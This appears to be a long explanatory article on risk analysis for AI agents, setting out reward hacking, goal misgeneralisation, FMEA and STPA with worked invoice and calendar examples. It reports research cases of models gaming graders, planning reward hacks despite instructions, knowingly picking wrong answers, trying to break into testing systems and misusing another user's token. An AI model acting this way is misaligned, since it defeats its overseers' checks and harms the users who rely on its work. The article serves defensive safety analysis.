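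Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a closer equivalent of CoinRun. They trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy after the same training.

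Several models still worked out the right answer and then chose the wrong letter. An AI judge found this in about 66% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B, while a simpler check of the final number in its reasoning found 19%. The exact rate is uncertain, but by either measure, some wrong answers didn't come from an inability to do the maths.

An unintended goal can also depend on a label. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that would either answer questions labelled A and refuse those labelled B, or do the reverse. They then trained it only on questions labelled A. Its accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions labelled B. In another version, the cue was the year, and training on tasks from 2025 didn't carry over to tasks from 2026. Because the researchers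 built the weakness in, these results show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

The most worrying cue is the grader. A model that does whatever it believes the grader rewards will look well trained as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates these. The researchers took saved versions of o3 from partway through its training and trained copies of each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other stated the opposite. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

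A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader apparently grew during training. These versions had no safety training, so the rates don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. But the goal identified in the experiment, "do what the grader rewards", is hard to remove because it earns full reward on any task a grader scores. By contrast, more varied training levels can separate "get the coin" from "go right".

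### Is "misreading" the right word?

A misreading requires a wrong inference, but some of the models above seem to have understood what people wanted. After o3 planned its trick with the graphics-chip routine, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

METR also tried adding instructions to a different task, with 20 runs for each wording (results reproduced in Rogero). The model planned to reward hack 80% of the time with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With so few runs, these differences could be due to chance. But if the model had simply misunderstood what the designer wanted, telling it to use only intended methods should have helped far more. AISI likewise saw models consider whether an action would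 be cheating and then go ahead.

Other evidence suggests that models may sometimes cheat because they misread the context. On some tasks, o3 consistently said its shortcut matched the user's intentions. METR suggests that models may see a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, which would be a misreading of the setting. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed, "potentially due to genuine misunderstanding". In one of METR's programming tasks, the agent often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, but the agent was also wrong about what its environment contained.

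A model's later explanation can't settle why it acted as it did. It may say an action was allowed because it believes that, or because that answer tends to satisfy whoever is asking. A correct statement also doesn't prove that the model used that knowledge when it acted, since the models trained on option A could write out the right answer and then choose another letter.

The one-correction test is a better guide. By that test, "misreading" is the wrong word for o3's hacking in METR's experiment, because stating the intention made little difference. It fits better where clear limits change what the agent does, as they did for many overeager actions in the paired-prompt experiments. It applies only loosely to CoinRun, where training produced the wrong one of two goals that fitted the rewards and the finished agent didn't misunderstand any request. A threat model should include all these cases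 and record whether telling the agent what people want has been enough to stop the behaviour.

### Two questions for the threat model

Specification gaming adds a question to the threat model: **which measure could the agent satisfy while defeating its purpose?** A team can list everything that scores the agent or tells it when to stop, including tests, customer ratings, approval by a second model and targets in its instructions. The instruction "Make all the tests pass" gives the agent a proxy goal even if the team never trains a model. For each measure, the team looks for the easiest way to meet it and checks whether the agent can see or change the scoring.

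The team should also consider what the agent would do if it couldn't meet the target honestly. AISI set a model a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

Goal misgeneralisation suggests a different question: **which cue held in every test but may fail in use?** Most teams can't inspect the tasks a developer trained the model on, but they can look at their own tests and examples and write down what these have in common, such as the session length, the year, the file layout or the kind of customer. Shah and colleagues trained one game-playing agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Every test also has in common that the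 agent is being tested, so an agent that behaves well because it expects a grader could pass them all.

The entries below apply one question to each agent.

| | Coding agent judged by its tests | Support agent judged by closed tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which measure could it satisfy while defeating its purpose? | Which cue held in every test but may fail in use? |
| Weak point | The visible tests check features separately, and the agent can edit them | In every test conversation, the customer stopped writing only after the agent had solved the problem |
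| What could go wrong | The agent memorises test inputs, weakens a test or builds features that don't work together | The agent closes the ticket of a customer who has given up or is waiting for a spare part |
| Damage | The team releases software that fails for its users | Customers miss refund deadlines, and the company doesn't learn about a fault |
| How to check | Run hidden tests that combine features, and compare the pass rates | Contact a sample of customers whose tickets the agent closed after they went quiet |
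| First change to make | Keep some tests where the agent can't read or edit them | Add test customers who go quiet with their problem unsolved |

The support entry assumes that closing the ticket was correct in every test, so the measure was sound there and only the cue was misleading. The same agent also needs an entry for stock replies, where the measure itself is flawed.

In CoinRun, the error became much rarer when the researchers moved the coin in just 2% of training levels, which gives some reason to think that adding a few awkward cases to training can help. The same percentage may not be enough for other systems. Adding a case to a test doesn't change the agent, so the team still has to retrain it, give it better examples or restrict what it can do.

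Retraining can also leave the old goal partly in place. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports maze experiments with more than 100 training sequences, in which agents kept some attraction to features of their first goal after learning a second. Mishra and colleagues continued training their models with the correct answers shuffled, and some recovered on maths. But two of the three retrained copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose option A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions. After fixing the support agent, the team should therefore test it on other kinds of silence, such as when a colleague hasn't yet approved a refund.

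## How does failure mode and effects analysis find misreadings?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through the system one function at a time and writes down how each could fail. This can draw the team's attention to details an agent could misread, such as two suppliers with similar names. The team is unlikely to notice these by asking which measure the agent could game or which cue its tests had in common, because those questions help find errors that come from scoring and training.

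The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and set it out in a 1949 procedure, MIL-P-1629, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. It later spread to aerospace, semiconductors and consumer products. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou (2022) in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*.

### From functions to a number

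The steps below combine Barsalou's account with ASQ's *FMEA*, a guide from the American Society for Quality.

1. Divide the system into functions and name each with a verb and a noun, such as "match supplier".
2. List the ways each function could fail. These are the failure modes.
3. Trace each failure mode forward to its effects and back to its causes.
4. Rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the worst effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is rated backwards, so a 10 means that existing checks will almost certainly miss the failure.
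5. Multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN).
6. Choose actions for the most serious entries, and give each action an owner and a deadline.
7. Rate the entries again once the actions are in place.

The formula in step 5 is

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

which gives a number between 1 and 1,000.

### Treating an inference as a function

It is more useful to treat each inference the agent has to make as a function than to list the agent's components, such as a model, a harness, some tools and perhaps a memory. In a component list, "the model gives a wrong output" is a failure mode that covers nearly everything and suggests no particular fix. The team can list the inferences by walking through the task, since the same model makes all of them and no diagram shows them separately.

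In a hypothetical example, an AI agent in a small company's accounts department reads the mailbox where suppliers send invoices, matches each supplier to a record, schedules payments of up to £10,000 and archives old records. The company recently merged two accounting systems, so many suppliers have two records.

| Inference | One way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Identify the sender | The agent takes a supplier's "please pay today" for an instruction from the finance manager |
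| Resolve a name | It matches an invoice from Harlow Print to the record for Harlow Printing Supplies |
| Infer the scope | Told to "clear the March backlog", it also pays invoices that a colleague is disputing |
| Judge whether an act can be undone | It assumes that anyone can restore an archived record, but the archive deletes attachments after 30 days |

These four functions cover sources, instructions and part of the state of the environment. A team should add functions for checking the other facts its agent relies on, telling a live system from a test, and working out the task's purpose. For each function, the team can ask whether the agent might skip the inference, get it wrong, make it too late or reach different answers on different runs. For example, an agent skips "resolve a name" if it never checks whether there is a second Harlow.

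Barsalou points out that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain the analyst looks. A wrong match is a cause of failure in "schedule payment" but a failure mode of "match supplier to record". Treating it as a failure mode is better for finding misreadings, because the analyst then has to fill in the cause column with why the agent got the match wrong, which is often something the team can change.

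### Three rows for "match supplier to record"

Both the agent and the ratings in this worksheet are invented. The occurrence ratings use one of the scales reproduced by the University of Idaho, on which 3 means one event in 25,000, 5 means one in 500 and 9 means one in three.

| Failure mode | Cause | Worst effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the invoice to a different company with a similar name | The agent compares names and ignores company numbers | Several payments go to a company that then becomes insolvent, and the money is lost | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
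| Matches the invoice to the supplier's outdated record | The merger left duplicate records | The bank returns the payment and a clerk has to send it again | 4 | 9 | 6 | 216 |
| Finds no record for a supplier that has changed its name | The record has only the old name | A clerk has to look up the supplier, and the payment is a little late | 3 | 5 | 2 | 30 |

The first row gets a detection rating of 8 because very little would look wrong. Even a bank's check that the name matches the account would pass, since both come from the same wrong record. The company might not learn of the error until the real supplier complains, and by then the agent may have reused the wrong record for later invoices.

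In the third row, the agent fails to find the record but passes the invoice to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie's *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) would count that as reliable behaviour, because the agent recognised that it lacked support for a conclusion and didn't invent one. The row is still worth keeping, as the next step shows.

| Failure mode | Action | New ratings | New RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
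| Different company | Require the company number to match, and have a clerk check it before the first payment | 9 × 2 × 4 | 72 |
| Outdated record | Merge the duplicates | 4 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
| No record found | None | 3 × 7 × 2 | 42 |

The third row's rating got worse, even though no one had acted on that row, because the stricter matching rule rejects more genuine invoices and clerks have to look them up. This is probably a good tradeoff, but a team that re-rated only the rows it had acted on wouldn't notice it.

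The severity in the first row is still 9 because a check before payment doesn't make a lost payment smaller. Barsalou explains that lowering severity usually takes a change of concept. In Barsalou's example, a university planning new housing rated high renovation costs 7 for severity, then reduced this to 3 by switching to interior rooms whose layout was easy to change. The accounts department could similarly lower the £10,000 limit, or hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it.

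### Why 216 can mean two different things

Before the actions, the first two rows had the same RPN, 216, although one describes a rare error that could ruin the company and the other a frequent nuisance. They tie because the formula gives severity, occurrence and detection equal weight. Thirteen combinations of ratings produce an RPN of 216. The 1,000 possible combinations yield only 120 different RPNs, according to an article in Quality Digest.

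A more basic objection is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning that they show order but not how far apart things are. An 8 for severity is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so Quality Digest calls multiplying such ratings mathematically invalid.

The occurrence scale shows how large the distortion can be. A rating of 9 is three times a rating of 3, but one event in three is about 8,300 times as frequent as one in 25,000. If the company handles 2,500 invoices a year, the agent would pick an outdated record about 833 times a year and the wrong company about once in ten years. Suppose each returned payment costs £5 of a clerk's time:

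$$833 \times £5 \approx £4{,}200 \text{ a year}$$

The rare error would have to lose about £42,000 each time to cost as much on average. So the two rows might deserve similar scores if only average cost mattered, though the RPN would have produced them by luck. But a small company can absorb £4,200 a year and might not survive losing £42,000 at once. Pan and colleagues similarly point out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average can hide the ones that matter most.

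The car industry has been moving away from the RPN for years. AIAG (2008), a manual from a North American industry body, suggested not using it as the main measure of risk, and AIAG (2012) advised against setting a threshold above which a team must act. ASQ's guide nevertheless has an example with a threshold of 125. An older safeguard described in Quality Digest required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, and would have singled out the wrong-company row.

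VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains that AIAG and its German counterpart replaced the RPN with "action priority" in 2019. A team looks up its three ratings in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection, and gets a priority of High, Medium or Low. A High entry needs an action or a written justification for taking none.

Action priority separates some rows that have the same RPN. Barsalou compares ratings of 10, 6 and 2 with ratings of 2, 6 and 10. Both have an RPN of 120, but the first is High and the second is Low. Action priority doesn't separate the two rows with an RPN of 216, because both are High. The team also has to sort by severity to put the wrong-company row first.

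Switching from RPN to action priority can also reduce the work. In Barsalou's simulation of 10,000 sets of ratings, 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, while 3,199 had a High action priority. The simulation used every rating equally often, which real worksheets don't, so the reduction for a particular team could be quite different.

After the team's actions, the wrong-company row drops from High to Low entirely because of the better detection rating, since the table treats occurrence ratings of 2 and 3 alike. If the clerks approve payments without comparing the company numbers, detection should still be 8 and the row should still be High. A dangerous error can therefore look solved on the worksheet because of a check that nobody has tested.

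Sorting by severity first seems the best of these options for misreadings, because a team can work out much of the severity from the agent's permissions and the state of the backups, but often has to guess the occurrence rating.

### FMEA for AI systems

Researchers first adapted FMEA mainly to the social and ethical risks of machine learning. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) lists earlier proposals to use FMEA for internal audits and for finding unfair outcomes, and applies it to the development of text-to-image systems. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners about FMEA and STPA, another hazard analysis method. It concludes that the methods could give risk assessment a suitable structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. An agent whose prompts and tools change every week has the same problem, since each change can make old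 ratings wrong.

Pan and colleagues' version, AI-FMEA, better suits a team with an agent. It sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which the agent acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents and their governance. Relying on an outdated memory is a failure in the loop, and exceeding its authority is a failure in the agent's conduct. The worksheet lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, warning signs and controls.

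The analysis lists misreadings mostly as causes. "Mistaken target" is one of four causes of unsafe actions, along with ambiguous operating procedures, excess permissions and the lack of a way to roll back. The warning signs include an action that doesn't match the authorised scope and an attempt to run a destructive command. Another row, on evaluations that affect real systems, lists overlap with real targets as a cause and verifying the target as a control, so it is closer to an entry for misreading the setting than anything in the Microsoft or OWASP lists.

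This is a good starting list, but a team should add separate rows for "mistaken target". Better operating procedures won't help an agent that confuses two Harlows, and a rollback won't help if the money has gone. Pan and colleagues also leave out the 1–10 ratings, which is sensible for a general worksheet because the same mistake can be far more serious in one company than in another.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use FMEA after an agent starts running, to decide which failures a person should look at. They replace detection with exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. That makes sense for failures that a monitor has already detected. They use four severity levels instead of ten, and each level determines a response, from automatic handling to stopping the process.

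Researchers tested this on an early-stage system that checked audit documents, using 220 runs on synthetic files. The rules sent 10,210 findings to automatic tracking and 243 to people, which would save reviewers much time. But the monitors couldn't distinguish runs containing deliberately planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together masked the difference. The experiment shows that FMEA can sort findings, but it gives no reason to think that the monitors would detect a wrongly matched supplier.

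A team might also ask a language model to fill in the worksheet. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review of such tools, finds that language models speed up the writing and suggest new failures, but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. A model's suggestions are useful for steps 2 and 3, but people still need to check them and decide the ratings.

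### Occurrence ratings with no data

ASQ says that missing data limits FMEA by making its ratings unreliable. A car manufacturer may have years of records on a similar part, but a team with a new agent usually has only a few weeks of testing. The team also can't use published incident reports to estimate how often a failure occurs. Pan and colleagues use such reports only to identify causes.

The wrong-company row shows how much a rating can assume. Suppose the team tests the agent on 300 representative invoices and sees no wrong company. By the same calculation as for the 720 prompt injections, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about

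$$\frac{3}{300} = 1\%$$

On the scale used here, a rate of one in 100 scores 6. If the team used that bound instead of its guess of 3, the RPN would double from 216 to 432. To support a 3 with the same confidence, the team would need about 75,000 invoices without an error, or 30 years of this company's post.

The meaning of an occurrence rating of 3 also varies between scales. On another scale in the University of Idaho's table, it means about one event in 1.7 million, which is 67 times rarer. Action priority doesn't avoid the problem either. An occurrence rating of 1 makes the result Low for every severity, so a team that guesses "this will never happen" doesn't have to act on it.

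Severity ratings can lack evidence too. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* rates a range of agent failures by the harm's scope and reversibility, how autonomously the agent was acting and how easily someone could detect the problem. It describes these ratings as the authors' own illustrative judgements. A team that used the ratings in an RPN would count detection twice, once within severity and once as a separate factor.

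*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that when data are sparse, analysts collect expert estimates in a structured way, check how well calibrated the experts are, and state the uncertainty. A small team may only need to write "unknown, at most 1 in 100 from 300 tests" next to the rating. The team can refine that estimate later if the agent's logs record how many matches it made and how many a clerk had to correct.

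### When every part works as designed

FMEA usually examines one failure at a time and assumes everything else is working. Barsalou notes that it can therefore miss failures that need several events together. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which it would be hard to name any failed part: an assistant retrieves a maintenance procedure that a newer one has replaced, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

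The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the company tells it to archive any supplier with no payments for two years, and to match each invoice to the closest name among the active records. Both rules work as intended. The firm that services the lift every third year then sends an invoice. Its record has been archived, so the agent matches the invoice to another company with a similar name and schedules a payment to that company.

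A careful team might discover this while tracing causes, and add "the right record is in the archive" to the wrong-company row. But the worksheet doesn't prompt the team to look for this, because the archiving row covers only ways archiving could fail, and archiving didn't fail. The error came from the agent's assumption that every current supplier had an active record. STPA is better suited to finding such errors because it examines a controller's assumptions about what it controls.

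## How does analysing the AI as a controller find misreadings?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats accidents as failures of control between the parts of a system. The analyst looks for decisions that could be dangerous, then asks what assumptions would lead a person or program to make each one. The method suits the misdirected payment for the lift service, where both of the agent's rules worked as intended.

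*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example that involves no AI. A rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars parked on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. Every device worked as designed, but the designers had treated movement with the engine off as a sign of theft, which was wrong on a ferry.

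### From losses to loss scenarios

The first of STPA's four steps is to define what the analysis should prevent. A loss is anything stakeholders find unacceptable, such as money the accounts department can't recover. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, such as "the company has scheduled a payment to a business it doesn't owe". The analyst then restates the hazard as a constraint, which here is that the company must not schedule such payments. Leveson and Thomas warn against naming causes this early, so "the agent misreads an invoice" doesn't belong in the list of hazards. Listing it would draw the team towards one explanation before anyone had looked for others.

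Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback each controller receives. In the accounts department, the finance manager instructs the agent, and the agent sends commands to the payment system and the supplier records. A data-flow diagram would have much the same parts but wouldn't prompt anyone to ask whether the agent gets the information it needs for each decision. The drawing already shows a problem, because the agent can archive supplier records but can search only active ones.

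In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Leaving out a necessary command counts too.

| How the action is unsafe | Example from the accounts department |
|---|---|
| Not given | The agent doesn't put a hold on an invoice that a colleague is disputing |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The agent schedules a payment to a company that didn't send the invoice |
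| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent schedules a first payment before a clerk has checked the company number |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent lifts a hold while the dispute is still open |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. The second category includes the right command with the wrong amount, such as a payment of £9,000 instead of £900. The last applies only to actions that continue over time, so it fits a hold but not a single payment.

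Each entry has to describe the true situation and leave out what the agent believed. For example, the team would write "the agent schedules a payment to a company that didn't send the invoice" without adding "because it confuses two suppliers", which is only one of several possible causes. The team also lists unsafe actions that an existing check should catch, since the check may fail. It would list "sends project files to the wrong person" even if the agent already asks for confirmation before sending.

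The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. A controller may break down, receive a bad command from another controller, choose badly, or act on a false belief. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to consider correct commands that something else garbles or fails to carry out, as may have happened when a Codex agent's folder name got lost between two command-line programs.

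### What would the agent have to believe?

A controller's process model is its representation of the thing it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft that was landing. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, which produced a false touchdown signal. The computer's process model then showed the craft as on the ground, so the computer disabled the thrusters and the craft crashed. In the handbook's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the computer disabled the thrusters 40 metres above the surface. The engineers expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements.

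A misreading has the same structure. Let *x* be the true situation and *b* the situation the agent believes it is in. An action *a* fits the pattern if it would be safe in the believed situation but is unsafe in the true one:

$$a \in \text{Safe}(b) \quad\text{and}\quad a \notin \text{Safe}(x)$$

If the action would be unsafe even in situation *b*, the fault is probably in the control algorithm, which is how the controller chooses its actions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 used an access token it knew belonged to another user, so correcting its beliefs about the token would not have helped.

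Leveson and Thomas use "process model" to mean a controller's beliefs about other controllers, past actions and the surrounding environment, as well as the process it controls. The term therefore covers an agent's beliefs about who wrote an email, what the manager's instruction permits, or whether a system is live.

For each belief that could lead to an unsafe action, the analyst asks what information produced the belief and how that information could mislead. The handbook gives four possibilities, which the examples here apply to the wrong-payment case.

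| What goes wrong | Example | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback is incorrect | Harlow Print's record contains the company number of Harlow Printing Supplies | Check the records against the public register |
| The feedback is correct, but the agent misinterprets or ignores it | The search returns both Harlows with their numbers, and the agent chooses by name | Reject any payment whose company number doesn't match the invoice |
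| The feedback arrives late or not at all | A supplier's change of name reaches the records a week after its first invoice under the new name | Hold invoices from unfamiliar names until the records are up to date |
| The necessary feedback doesn't exist | The search leaves out archived suppliers, so the lift firm appears to have no record | Include archived records in the search |

The agent might make the same wrong payment in all four cases, but a fix for one may not work for the others. The FMEA worksheet was likely to miss the error in the last row.

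An agent's beliefs can also become outdated. It may read the list of disputed invoices in the morning and still rely on it in the afternoon, after a colleague has added three more. Leveson and Thomas describe a related flaw in which a controller assumes that its last command worked. For example, an agent might schedule a payment and mark the invoice as settled without checking whether the bank accepted the payment. For both errors, the analyst can ask when the agent last checked the fact and what could have changed since.

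Engineers can find a conventional brake controller's process model in its code. A language model has no such list of beliefs to inspect, and its own account of what it believed is weak evidence. The analyst has to propose a belief that would explain the action, then test that explanation by correcting the belief and rerunning the task. Anthropic did something similar when it replayed the security incidents, and the results for Claude Mythos 5 suggest that better feedback won't always fix the behaviour.

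### A calendar agent reveals a medical appointment

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change an event and send email. In the paper's example, the user's new appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 pm and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment.

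There is no attacker in this example. The user approved the new time, and the people at the meeting needed to know about it. The agent may have taken permission to move the meeting as permission to explain why, which would be a scope error, or it may not have considered privacy at all. Doshi and colleagues don't need to settle this, because they start from the people affected:

1. They list the stakeholders and what each one values. The user values privacy, and the other people at the meeting value prompt news of changes.
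2. They turn each value into a loss, in this case a leak of private information or a late notice.
3. They ask what the system could do to cause each loss, such as putting private details in an email.
4. They decide which losses are worth preventing and write a requirement for each.

This produces two requirements. Notification emails may contain only essential event details and must not reveal private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it. The agent must also promptly notify all other attendees whenever it changes an event.

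A program can't reliably tell whether a reason is personal, so Doshi and colleagues turn the requirements into rules about data and tool calls:

| Requirement | Enforceable rule |
|---|---|
| Keep private information out of notifications | The details of an event are private to everyone who isn't attending it, and anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private from its recipient. |
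| Notify attendees promptly | Every change to an event must be followed directly by one email to each attendee. |

Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so the first rule keeps its details out of his email, even if nobody predicted that the appointment's title would be embarrassing. By contrast, a second model that screens outgoing mail for sensitive text could miss what the title implies.

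The rules are then sorted into four tiers:

- **Block:** private data may not go into an email.
- **Require:** after each change, the agent must email every attendee once.
- **Allow:** the first notification to each attendee can go out without the user confirming that it is necessary.
- **Confirm:** the user must approve any email that includes private information.

Doshi and colleagues want a separate program to check each tool call before it runs, so that enforcement doesn't depend on the agent following the rules. They would ask for confirmation only for ambiguous or high-stakes actions, because people get used to frequent prompts.

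A rule can also be too strict. One cautious policy they suggest is to block all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. Taken literally, that would stop this agent from doing its job, since it has to check the calendar for a clash and then email the attendees. They also suggest hiding unrelated events before the agent writes the email, which avoids this problem.

To check the approach, the researchers described the tools, data labels and rules in Alloy, a logic-based modelling language. Alloy's analyser examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set limit. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants.

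The result is preliminary because it applies to a simplified model of the system, and Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would check a real agent's tool calls. It also depends on correct labels. They propose that every tool label its data, for example as private or public, and that an "unsure" label trigger a request for confirmation. If a tool labelled the medical appointment public, the block would not apply, and the agent could send the same email.

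The two requirements don't cover every mistake either. Doshi and colleagues mention that the agent could accidentally reschedule a high-priority meeting. The agent would still meet both requirements as long as it promptly told everyone the wrong new time.

### The supervisor's beliefs about the agent

People who supervise an agent also have process models, which can be just as wrong as the agent's. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which people could lose control of a system that contains AI. In this analysis, the controller is human, and the AI is part of what that person controls. The causes include flawed process models, in which the person believes something false, and incomplete ones, in which the person lacks a fact they need.

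In one hypothetical case, an intelligence agency uses an agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages. The agent discovers patterns that predict threats better than the terms its supervisors chose, and starts using those instead. The supervisors notice that it has stopped flagging some of their terms and "correct" it, which makes a missed threat more likely. The supervisors' process model was incomplete because they didn't know why the agent had changed its behaviour.

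Barrett and colleagues exclude systems with an AI controller from their analysis, but a team can use their prompts for both the finance manager and the agent. The table applies four of the prompts to each in turn. The beliefs in the last two columns are invented examples, and all are false.

| Flaw in the process model | The manager's belief about the agent | The agent's belief about its work |
|---|---|---|
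| Overestimates a capability | The agent compares company numbers | The payment system rejects payments to the wrong company |
| Misses a change in conditions | The agent is as accurate as it was before the accounting systems merged | Each supplier still has only one record |
| Gets the goal wrong | The agent is trying to pay the right companies, when its tests rewarded only an empty queue | "Clear the backlog" means paying every invoice, including disputed ones |
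| Predicts because feedback arrives too fast to react to | This week's payments are fine because last week's were | The unread emails in a busy mailbox are routine because the earlier ones were |

The first row shows how two false beliefs can combine. The manager relies on the agent to compare company numbers, and the agent relies on the payment system, so nobody compares them. A team that analysed only the agent might miss this.

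Barrett and colleagues call their tables preliminary and non-exhaustive, so the tables are more useful as prompts than as a checklist for a team to complete.

### Adding an attacker

STPA-Sec extends the method to security. The analyst still works from losses to unsafe control actions, but also asks how an adversary could cause those actions. According to Leveson and Thomas, the only addition is to ask, at each point where feedback or a command could go wrong, whether somebody could have forged, altered, intercepted or exposed it.

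*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA-Sec to medical devices that contain AI. In one example, a glucose meter sends readings through a phone to a model that predicts how much insulin a patient needs. An attacker who changes a reading on its way to the phone can cause a dangerous dose even though the model works as designed. The model predicts the dose from a false reading, as it would if the meter were faulty.

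A fraudster could register a company with a name close to a real supplier's and send the accounts department an invoice. The agent would then hold the same kind of false belief as when it confuses the two Harlows by accident. The team can list both causes under one unsafe action and estimate the likelihood of each separately.

### Does STPA find more than FMEA?

In the lift firm invoice example, an analyst using FMEA finds the archived record only if they happen to think of it as a cause of a wrong match. An analyst using STPA starts with a payment to the wrong company and asks what the agent believed about the records, where that belief came from and whether any feedback was missing, which leads more directly to the archive. However, in FMEA the team also rates each failure, which helps them decide whether to address the wrong match before the late payment.

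Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, chose STPA over FMEA to study coding agents inside AI companies, arguing that FMEA is less suited to risks that come from how parts interact. The difference is smaller if a team treats each inference as a function, as in the invoice worksheet. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. STPA records those judgements so that others can challenge them, but the results still depend on them.

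Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that, in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and studies by other researchers only partly support the claim.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond. They report 13 hazards found by both, nine only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. Their detailed list has 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA match, because two others each correspond to a pair of FMEA hazards. By either count, STPA missed eight hazards that FMEA found.

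STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for missing or delayed communication, and none of the hazards that only FMEA found came from interactions between components. But a different person carried out each analysis, so some of the differences may reflect the analyst rather than the method. Sulaman and colleagues also note that STPA has no step for ranking hazards. Leveson and Thomas partly address this by ranking the losses and tracing each hazard back to them. This orders hazards by how bad the outcome would be but leaves out how often they might occur.

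The evidence on how long STPA takes goes against the handbook's claim. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer, and the students found the three methods about equally easy to use. Experienced analysts might work faster, and a count of requirements doesn't show how many of them would prevent a serious accident.

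Neither study involved an AI agent. STPA is probably better at finding missing or stale information, since analysts using it check for both directly, but nobody has shown that it finds more misreadings than a careful FMEA of the agent's inferences.

Language models can reduce some of the work of identifying hazards, but people still have to decide which ones matter. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends walking trails. They identified 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders, and the model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. With human supervision, they merged these into 50, still far more than the usual maximum of seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend. They designed controls for only three.

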